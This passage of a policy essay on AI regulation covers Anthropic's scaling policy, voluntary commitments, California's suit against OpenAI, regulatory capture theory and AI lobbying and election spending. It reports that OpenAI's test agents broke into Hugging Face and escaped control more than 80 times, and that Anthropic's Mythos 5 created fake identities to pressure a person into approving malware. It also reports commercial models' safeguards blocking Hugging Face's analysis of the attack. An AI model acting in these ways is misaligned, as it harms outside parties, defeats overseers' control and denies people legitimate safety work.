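Anthropic is the best test of this because it has presented itself as unusually concerned with safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead built the new policy around published safety plans and risk reports.

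A two-month pause would leave Anthropic in the lead if it were six months ahead, but behind if it were level with a rival. So the new policy makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when every company is under the most pressure to hurry. This fits the theory well, but competition is also a convenient explanation for a company that wants more freedom anyway, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much competition influenced the decision.

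OpenAI's conduct, however, is some evidence that competition had not made restraint impossible. After the July attack, it delayed several large training runs. On 28 September, it postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. No federal statute on AI required either decision, and the delays were presumably expensive.

However, OpenAI slowed down after a very public accident, when several state attorneys general were already asking questions, and it could resume whenever it chose. The two companies' behaviour suggests that competition weakens promises of restraint but does not always stop companies from holding back. The size of this effect is hard to measure.

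### What voluntary commitments achieved

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders;
- share information about risks with one another and with the government;
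- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
- publish reports on what their models can do and how safe they are.

The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House set up no system for checking whether they did.

Journalist Melissa Heikkilä made the first serious check for a 2024 MIT Technology Review article. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on testing and on marking AI-generated content, but less on information sharing and public reporting.

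Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point for each "yes" that the documents supported. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

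The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point for sharing information with the government. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing. (The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because none of the other five companies scored more than two points out of three.)

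These scores measure published evidence, not conduct. A company may protect its model weights well but say little about it, partly because details could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and some commitments made little sense for some signatories. However, the scoring also gave companies credit for things they might have done anyway, and for good steps that their other behaviour contradicted. The study therefore shows that the public could not tell whether companies had kept their promises, but it does not establish that they broke half of them.

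The events of 2026 are stronger evidence. OpenAI had the highest score, but its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of cyber capabilities, the type of test that the companies had promised to carry out. A company can keep a promise to test its models and still run the tests dangerously.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that AI companies also often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Google disclosed its three break-ins after a newspaper enquired about them. OpenAI improved its procedures that September by adding an internal process for raising safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). But a month later it disclosed four more incidents, including two it rated "critical" that it had taken months to discover or disclose,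 according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or researchers had found. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, so the difference suggests that legal powers can uncover incidents that companies don't disclose voluntarily. This is only one case, and Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation.

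Voluntary oversight depends on a company's continued consent, which the company has most reason to withdraw when the findings would be damaging. However, companies may adopt voluntary measures quickly and adjust them easily. METR praised the access it received in August as "an excellent precedent", and in November OpenAI announced a pilot that would let METR and three other groups examine experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that OpenAI may still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, and that one of the groups may study only models and training periods agreed in advance. A White House accord that several companies signed in September 2026 is not binding either.

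### Whether government would do better

New regulation could make matters worse even if the first four premises are all true. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and proposed safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and enforcement, possibly including licences. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper also warned that too much regulation could stifle innovation.

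A duty to report might have helped in July 2026. If OpenAI had been required to tell an agency in May that AI agents were reaching the internet without permission, an official might have asked why the tests were continuing. But the official might also have decided the matter was not urgent, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

**Rules may come too early.** David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

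Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many of the thresholds for frontier models missed the "reasoning" models that developers began making later, which gain much of their ability from an extra stage of training. Ball suggests regulating frontier AI companies instead of individual models, since companies change less quickly. This approach would also have covered OpenAI's internal research model.

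Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to reverse if they prove mistaken, and did not conclude that governments should wait. A duty to report accidents fits this advice, because Congress could repeal it easily and would learn from the reports in the meantime. A system of licences would be harder to undo, since companies would invest in meeting its terms and might then defend it against newcomers.

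**Existing law may be enough.** On 16 November 2026 California became the first state to sue OpenAI over the July attack and other incidents. The suit relies on two old legal tools that do not mention AI. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading consumers about the safety of its testing, and that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it affected a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

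If California wins, the court could order OpenAI to test its models safely, which would weaken the case for a new statute. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and the state sued four months after the attack. A company can also avoid the claim about misleading statements by making no promises, just as it can avoid the FTC's power over deception.

The financial penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay $200,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled, the total could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from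 the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Ball is sceptical of a central regulator, but he also thinks that policing harmful uses of AI is not enough and that relying on liability alone has shortcomings. He proposes that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify developers who volunteer. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would help little in cases like the July attack, in which no customer misused a model, unless the certifiers also examined how a company tests its models.

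**Slower research has costs.** Suppose AI research will lead to a medical technology worth $100 billion a year, and a new rule delays it by one week. The delay costs about $1.9 billion. In the earlier example, a safeguard that halved the risk of disaster prevented $500 million of expected harm a year, so it would need almost four years to offset that loss. Strict rules can therefore cost more than they save unless the danger is greater than in the example or the delay is very short. This objection is weaker against rules about securing tests and reporting accidents, which need not delay research much.

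Safeguards can also hinder safety work, as Hugging Face found. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the material looked like a hacking attempt. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The American companies had adopted their safeguards voluntarily, but a law requiring similar ones could cause the same problem.

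**Rivals abroad may not slow down.** Z.ai's model also shows that American rules would not bind every capable developer. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its own soon. If American companies paused and foreign ones did not, the world might face the same dangers a little later, with the United States in a weaker position to respond. This is a serious argument against a compulsory pause by one country, but a poor one against requiring an American company to contain its own tests, since a foreign rival's carelessness would not have made the break-in at Hugging Face less harmful.

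Regulators can fail too. They may lack expertise, act slowly or come under the influence of the companies they oversee, and even a capable public body can have an accident. In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a simulated network. Anthropic disclosed in October that during the test the model had created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. If Congress required more tests of dangerous abilities but set no standards for running them, it could cause more such accidents.

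## What regulatory capture is and how to test for it

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry, through its own efforts, turns law or its enforcement away from the public interest and towards the industry's. People often use the term more loosely, for any rule that a company likes or any regulator that fails. Dal Bó (2006) gives two definitions in *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the economic research. The broad one covers special interests' influence on any type of state intervention, including taxes and laws on research. Under the narrow one, capture happens only when a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that should control it.

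The choice of definition can decide in advance whether oversight counts as captured. Nobody could have captured the oversight of private AI research in 2017 in the narrow sense, because no agency was responsible for it, while almost any successful lobbying would count as capture in the broad sense. The definition in the first sentence above falls between the two because it covers Congress as well as agencies but requires that the public lose something.

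### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler wrote the most influential account. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He was attacking the common view that governments regulate to protect the public. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

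Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state:

- money, such as the "air mail" subsidies that American airlines received even if they carried no mail;
- control over the entry of new rivals;
- help against substitutes, as when butter producers want the government to suppress margarine;
- price-fixing with the force of law.

He thought that an industry would often rather have the government limit new competitors than give it cash, because the cash would attract newcomers who would take a share. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. In the airline industry, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

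An industry can also use regulation against another industry. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways, Texas and Louisiana set a cargo limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

In return, an industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign money. Stigler therefore saw no point in criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, for favouring the railways. Its commissioners would behave differently only if their political support came from elsewhere.

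### Why five companies can outweigh 130 million households

Suppose Congress is considering a safety rule that would cost five AI companies $200 million each and give 130 million households a benefit worth $20 each. The companies would lose $1 billion in total and the households would gain $2.6 billion, a net gain of $1.6 billion. But each company has ten million times as much at stake as each household.

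Suppose one company can spend $10 million on a campaign that raises the chance of defeating the rule by 10 percentage points. This saves the company 0.10 × $200 million, or $20 million, on average, so the campaign is worth the money even if the other four companies contribute nothing. If the campaign raised the chance by only 4 points, it would save the company $8 million on average, and the company would not pay for it alone. But the five companies together would save $40 million, and they could easily agree to pay $2 million each.

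The households could raise far more. If each gave $1 to a campaign for the rule, they would have $130 million. Suppose this would raise the rule's chance of passing by 50 percentage points, with each dollar contributing equally. The value to a household of its own dollar would then be:

$20 × 0.5 ÷ 130,000,000 ≈ $0.00000008

A household that gives nothing still receives its $20 if the rule passes, so it has a reason to let others pay. Economists call this free riding. Most households would not even study the rule, because the time it takes is worth more than $20 to them.

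Elections only partly correct this. Stigler pointed out that people vote on many issues at once, so a legislator who refuses favours to ten industries may face ten well-funded opponents, while the voters who benefit from the refusals may not notice.

The companies do not always win. A charity or a rich donor can campaign for the households, and a politician may take up their cause to win votes. Stigler accepted that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, burdens an industry. The arithmetic also depends on people knowing what a rule is worth to them. Much of the benefit of an AI safety rule would be a lower chance of disaster, which is hard to value, although a frightening accident might make people easier to organise.

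### Politicians who need voters too

The economist Sam Peltzman extended Stigler's theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a politician needs support from both the industry and its customers, and stops helping the industry when another favour would lose more support than it gained.

This usually leaves the industry with less than it wants. Suppose a company can make a product for nothing, and could give away 100 units but sells one fewer for each dollar it charges. Its most profitable price is $50, at which it sells 50 units and earns $2,500. If a politician forces the price down to $45, the company sells 55 units and earns $2,475, which is only $25 less, while its customers gain about $260. The politician can please many voters at little cost to the company.

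By the same logic, a politician might pass a mild AI law that costs developers little and reassures the public. So a law's existence is poor evidence that the industry lacks influence, even if the industry complained about the law.

### Influence through information and outlook

A company also knows things that the government does not. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this with a legislature, an agency and a company. Suppose a power company's costs are $80 million a year, but it claims they are $100 million, and the legislature lets it charge customers enough to cover the higher figure. The agency sometimes discovers the true costs. If it reports them, the company loses $20 million a year, so the company would pay up to that much each year for the agency's silence, perhaps in the form of future jobs for its officials. The legislature can respond by rewarding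 officials for what they uncover, or by changing the pricing rule so that the company gains less from hiding its costs.

An industry can also use threats. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) mentions models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a subtler method in 2010, which she called information capture. When an agency invites comments on a proposed rule, a company with enough money can submit a huge volume of technical material. If companies send 10,000 pages to an agency whose five specialists can each read 50 pages a day, the reading alone takes 40 working days. A small charity may be unable to answer the material at all. Every page could be accurate, and the companies would still gain an advantage. (When Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI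 Regulation*, examined comments to federal agencies about AI, they found little support for the idea that comments alone work this way.)

James Kwak, another legal scholar, described cultural capture, which works through shared outlook, status and social ties. Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that the official comes to believe the industry's agenda best serves the public. For example, an official who admires AI researchers, meets them every week and has never met anyone harmed by an AI system may honestly conclude that a new rule would be foolish, without a bribe or a promise from anyone.

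Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from an official being persuaded by a good argument. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if companies deliberately shaped the official's outlook for their own benefit and the public lost as a result. They think cultural capture is more likely to weaken rules than to create barriers against newcomers, because all companies can unite in calling for less regulation, whereas a barrier helps some and hurts others.

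### Weakened rules and barriers to entry

Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases in which companies make rules or enforcement weaker than the public interest requires. In entry-barrier capture, which was Stigler's main concern, established companies use rules to keep out competitors. If AI developers persuaded an agency to stop inspecting them, that would be corrosive capture. If the largest developers instead obtained a licence requirement that cost $50 million to meet and did little for safety, they would have built a barrier against smaller firms.

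The two types need different remedies. Repealing the licence requirement would help the public, but repealing the inspection law would complete what the companies had started. Carpenter and Moss believe corrosive capture has been the more common complaint in recent decades. One of their examples is preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they oversaw.

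Capture also varies in strength. Suppose the five companies in the earlier example fail to defeat the safety rule but obtain an exemption that halves the benefit to households, to $1.3 billion, and cuts the companies' costs to $600 million. Society now gains $700 million instead of $1.6 billion. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the rule does so much harm that the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced it. Repealing a rule because industry influenced it may therefore lose a net benefit, such as the $700 million in this example.

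### The three-part test

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too easily. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

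**The public interest.** In the example, the claim is that the safety rule would make society $1.6 billion better off. Evidence that the benefit per household was below about $7.70, instead of $20, would refute this, because the total benefit would then be less than the $1 billion cost. At $5 per household, for example, the total would be $650 million, and companies that defeated the rule would have benefited the public by this measure.

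Besides costs and benefits, one possible measure is what democratic majorities repeatedly choose. In ProMarket, an economics publication, Carpenter suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works well when an agency neglects its statutory duties, but it is much less useful for AI research, on which Congress has enacted very little.

A test for regulatory capture has to identify a shift in what an agency does. For example, the agency might publish a strict draft rule and then a weak final one, or carry out 100 inspections one year and ten the next. A policy that has always suited the companies is not by itself evidence of a shift.

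Carpenter and Moss do not accept a motive as proof of capture, because nearly every industry has a motive to weaken its regulation. They do not accept a prediction either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older it grew, the more it would take the railways' view. Writers have quoted his prediction ever since as evidence of capture, but it does not establish what the Commission later did.

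Two other famous cases look weaker after close study. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and many scholars have assumed that existing stations wanted to keep out competition. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had used improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the decision. The second case is the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan found that special interests did pressure the agency, but that voters and elected legislators had also pushed it towards the industry and given it aims that could conflict.

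The third requirement is so demanding that hardly any case clearly meets it. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest American example, but they find the proof of cause incomplete even there. They admit that their test may miss real capture, but they think false accusations are the more common error. If an allegation fails the test for lack of documents, capture is unproven but may still have occurred.

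### Other explanations for weak oversight

Several other things can produce a weak rule or an idle agency:

| Explanation | Example | How it differs from capture |
|---|---|---|
| Low regulatory capacity | An agency wants to inspect AI laboratories but has two engineers | The agency lacks the means, whatever the industry wants |
| Sincere agreement | An official and a company separately conclude that a rule is premature | The official would hold the same view without the company |
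| Deregulation on principle | A president cuts rules in every sector | The policy comes from a general belief, and may also remove rules that companies like |
| Bribery | A company secretly pays an official to drop a case | Bribery is one possible means of capture, but a single corrupt decision need not mean a captured agency |
| Ordinary lobbying | Companies tell legislators that a bill contains a costly mistake | The public may gain from the correction, or the legislators may ignore it |

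Capture can also cause a lack of capacity. An agency may have only two engineers because companies lobbied Congress to cut its budget. If Congress cut every agency's budget in the same year, the general cuts would be a better explanation than the lobbying.

Regulators' dependence on companies for information can also be mistaken for capture. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that when a subject is very complex, even a regulator devoted to the public may make decisions that favour the industry, because it needs the industry's expertise. The result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

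Opposition to new rules can be principled. For example, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that courts can usually govern new technology, including AI, with old general laws on injuries, contracts and fraud. One of his reasons is that large technology companies would capture laws written specially for technology. An official who opposed an AI statute for that reason would not be captured, even if the companies were pleased.

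Dickinson's worry is reasonable, but it does not justify rejecting every rule. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) similarly argues, in discussing Stigler's work, that political distortions are common but regulation is not always worse than the problem it addresses.

### Whether there can be capture without a regulator

In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, the legal scholar Richard Posner (1974) criticised theories in which an agency starts out honest and the industry later takes it over. He asked why an industry strong enough to capture an agency could not have prevented its creation. If his reasoning is right, some of the most powerful industries may have no agency at all. His question is therefore relevant to industries without a specialised regulator, such as AI in 2017.

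There is a good case for calling it capture when companies defeat a useful rule, because the public loses as much as it would if they made the rule worthless after it passed. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers making law as well as applying it, so a legislature can also be captured. The AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also included a lack of regulation among the outcomes that worried them most.

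However, most bills fail for reasons that have nothing to do with capture. In Congress, a bill has to pass two chambers and usually survive a Senate filibuster and a possible veto. Carpenter and Moss also consider deregulation less likely to be capture when elected politicians carry it out, since voters can punish them. And if there has never been a rule, it is hard to say what policy has shifted from. The best solution is to compare what happened with what legislators would probably have done if the companies had not gotten involved.

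Two imaginary cases show how this works.

In the first, a state senate is about to vote on a bill requiring AI developers to report serious accidents. Independent economists estimate that its benefits far exceed its costs, 30 of the 40 senators support it, and the other chamber and the governor have promised to approve it. Five developers then privately tell the senate's leader that they will pay for campaigns against his party unless he drops the bill. He cancels the vote, and messages that later emerge in court confirm that the threat was the reason. This meets the test, although the state has no AI regulator. A critic could still dispute the economists' estimate.

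In the second case, a neighbouring state considers the same bill, and the same developers make the same threat. But the governor, who has opposed new business regulation throughout her career, has already promised a veto, and the bill's supporters are five votes short of overriding it. The senate's leader had decided to drop the bill before he heard from the developers. The developers got the outcome they wanted, but the bill would have failed without them, so this is not capture.

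A newspaper might report in both cases that the developers opposed the bill, spent money and won. Only the private messages, the vote counts and the order of events distinguish the two cases.

Influence is harder to detect if no legislator ever introduces a bill because everyone expects the companies to defeat it. There would be no threat or cancelled vote to discover. The three-part test would probably miss this influence unless legislators later explained why they had stayed silent, or researchers could compare the state with similar ones where the companies were weaker.

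### Whether the theory can explain any outcome

A sceptic might complain that capture theory can never be proved wrong. If AI companies defeat a bill, they have captured Congress, and if they support one, they want to keep out competitors. If a weak law passes, the companies must have diluted it, and if a strict one passes, it must suit the largest companies because only they can afford to comply.

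Stigler encouraged this type of reasoning when he wrote in 1975 that researchers should infer a policy's true purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll warned that this comes close to a tautology. Almost any regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. In the earlier example, the companies save $1 billion if the safety rule fails, and the households gain $2.6 billion if it passes. Someone gains either way, so we can't tell who caused the outcome just from the fact that someone gained.

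The theory can still make predictions that turn out to be wrong. Stigler expected large occupations concentrated in cities to obtain licensing laws earlier, because they had more votes and could organise more easily. He compared the dates of such laws across American states, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. His results on truck weights fitted the theory better. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where trucks threatened the railways less and where roads were better. But a government that cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, so the result on roads does little to separate the two theories.

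Posner also pointed out that the version of the theory he was criticising did not predict which industry a regulator would favour when it oversaw several competing ones, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did with railways, trucks and barges. Similarly, a chip maker may want to sell its best products to China, while an American AI developer may want to deny them to its Chinese rivals. If any decision about exports counts as "industry capture", the term explains nothing. To be useful, a claim of capture has to specify the companies and what they wanted before the decision.

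The three-part test answers the sceptic's objection to the extent that a claim of capture can fail each part. The claim that AI companies captured American policy would be much weaker if officials already held their views before the companies lobbied them, if the companies lost on the issues they cared about most, or if similar bills failed just as often where the companies did not lobby. The light regulation of 2017 raises the first problem, because it extended the internet policy of the 1990s.

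## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies

The newer AI companies began building lobbying operations in Washington around 2023, and in 2026 some of their founders and investors also spent heavily on elections. Public records show fairly well how much they spent and which subjects they raised. Whether the spending changed policy is much harder to establish, and it matters most to a claim of regulatory capture.

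### What lobbying reports contain

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company that employs lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter. Each report gives the company's total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, the offices it contacted and the names of its lobbyists. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending and four lobbyists, who contacted Congress, the White House and the Departments of Commerce and Labor about subjects such as copyright and cybersecurity.

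A company's lobbying reports do not have to say whether it supported or opposed a bill, how much it spent on each subject or which officials it met. Meta's total therefore covers children's online safety as well as AI. The reports also name only people who legally count as lobbyists, which generally requires spending at least 20% of their time for the client on lobbying. A chief executive who sees the president several times a year could be the company's most effective advocate without being named in the reports.

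Companies can calculate the total in two ways, as the law firm newsletter *Now Is the Time to Consider Changes to the Method* (2010) explains. The Act's own definitions leave out lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" campaigns, which urge the public to pressure legislators. The tax code's definitions include both but cover far fewer federal executive branch officials.

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported its lobbying spending under the tax code's definitions, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the Act's (Infobae, 2026), so comparisons between Nvidia and the other two are only approximate. A company that spent $1 million lobbying Congress, $500,000 lobbying state legislatures and $300,000 lobbying assistant secretaries in federal departments would report $1.3 million under the Act's definitions and $1.5 million under the tax code's. Because companies report only the total,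 outsiders cannot convert one figure into the other.

### How much the companies spent

The table gives average spending per quarter, in millions of dollars, based on the companies' own reports.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | at least 2 |
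| Nvidia | – | 0.16 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | – | 0.8 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

A dash marks a missing figure. The 2023 column covers only July to September, except for OpenAI, which had just registered and is covered from October to December. The averages for Alphabet and Microsoft in 2024 and 2025, and for Meta in 2024, cover the first nine months of the year.

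The 2023 figures, apart from OpenAI's, come from Axios (2023). Many of the later ones come from Issue One, a non-profit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Its *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* (Minkin, 2025) covers 2024 and 2025, and its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's total, and *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021.

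Meta, Google and Microsoft already spent heavily on lobbying in 2023, and the AI boom has changed their lobbying budgets much less than those of companies newer to lobbying. OpenAI spent about six times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in its first quarter of lobbying. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and now spends more than OpenAI.

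Google's 2023 figure covers Google alone, while the later figures cover all of Alphabet. The difference matters because Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives Google only $2.9 million for the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet's totals are probably higher because it owns other companies that lobby, such as the driverless-car firm Waymo.

### Two conflicts in the published totals

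Some published lobbying totals are higher than the totals companies report, probably because they add the fees that outside lobbying firms report. A company should already include those fees in its own total, so adding them probably counts some money twice.

PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) repeats a Financial Times figure of $1.8 million for OpenAI's lobbying spending in the first half of 2025, but Issue One's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (2025) gives $1.2 million. The company's own reports of $560,000 and $620,000 total $1.18 million, which matches the lower figure. Adding the fees to three outside firms listed in Ithildin's *OpenAI*, a page on an anonymous website, would bring the total to between $1.6 million and $1.8 million. Ithildin would be a weak source alone, but its quarterly figures for OpenAI's own spending add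 up to $5.01 million for 2023 to 2025, the same total that the Revolving Door Project (2026) gives.

The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had nearly doubled its spending, to $2.22 million, in the first half of 2026, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. That fits an earlier figure of $1.18 million but not $1.8 million, so the lower figure is the right one to use for comparisons over time.

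The figures for July to September 2026 also conflict. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together, but the companies' reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the two accounting methods. They can't explain it, because $5.79 million is the sum of the reported amounts, whichever method each company used.

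Infobae's other figures suggest a better explanation. It puts Nvidia's spending in the first nine months of 2026 at $6.04 million. Nvidia reported $1.25 million for the second quarter and $2.15 million for the third, which would leave $2.64 million for the first. But Nvidia had never reported more than $2 million in a single quarter before the third quarter of 2026. The watchdog's figures must therefore include money beyond Nvidia's own totals, most likely fees to outside firms. The comparable total for the three companies is $5.79 million.

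### What they lobbied on

- Anthropic lobbied in early 2026 on government purchases of AI and on "acceptable use", the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June also lists export controls, chip security, children's safety and the effects of AI on jobs.
- OpenAI's subjects in the third quarter of 2026 included copyright, cybersecurity tests for frontier models, oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for companies that share information with one another.
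- Nvidia raised export controls, competition policy, quantum computing and 6G networks in the same quarter.
- Meta lobbied in late 2025 on bills about children's online safety, AI regulation and exports of AI chips, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).
- Google and Microsoft have broad portfolios that include AI, privacy, content moderation, trade and digital taxes, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes.

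These companies often want different things. Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls, but Anthropic has publicly supported tight limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia has sought permission to sell. A figure for the AI industry's spending on exports that added their budgets together would combine spending on opposing positions.

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2020. But many of them worked for industries other than AI, some of which wanted more restrictions on AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

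### Two rival networks in the 2026 elections

Wealthy people in AI also tried to influence who sat in Congress, mainly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the group $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network has one arm for each party and a non-profit that can run advertisements on issues without disclosing its donors.

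Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, began a few months later as a counterweight. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the group $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. This condition may make little difference if the gift pays for work that other donors would have funded, since those donors could then spend their money on elections.

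Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake built up a large reserve, used it against candidates who favoured strict rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. If the approach works, legislators may change their positions to avoid becoming a target. Election records would not show this influence, because the super PAC would not have spent anything to gain it.

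### The defeat of Alex Bores

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. In June 2026 he sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's count from election records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for both sides, which is still nearly four times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on lobbying from July to September.

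Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The defeat kept the author of an AI law out of Congress, as Leading the Future had wanted. The side with more money lost, so the result is poor evidence that spending decided the race, but it could still frighten other legislators who are considering similar laws.

The victory hurt Leading the Future in other ways. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit (2026). In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge found that by the end of that month, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

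### The November results

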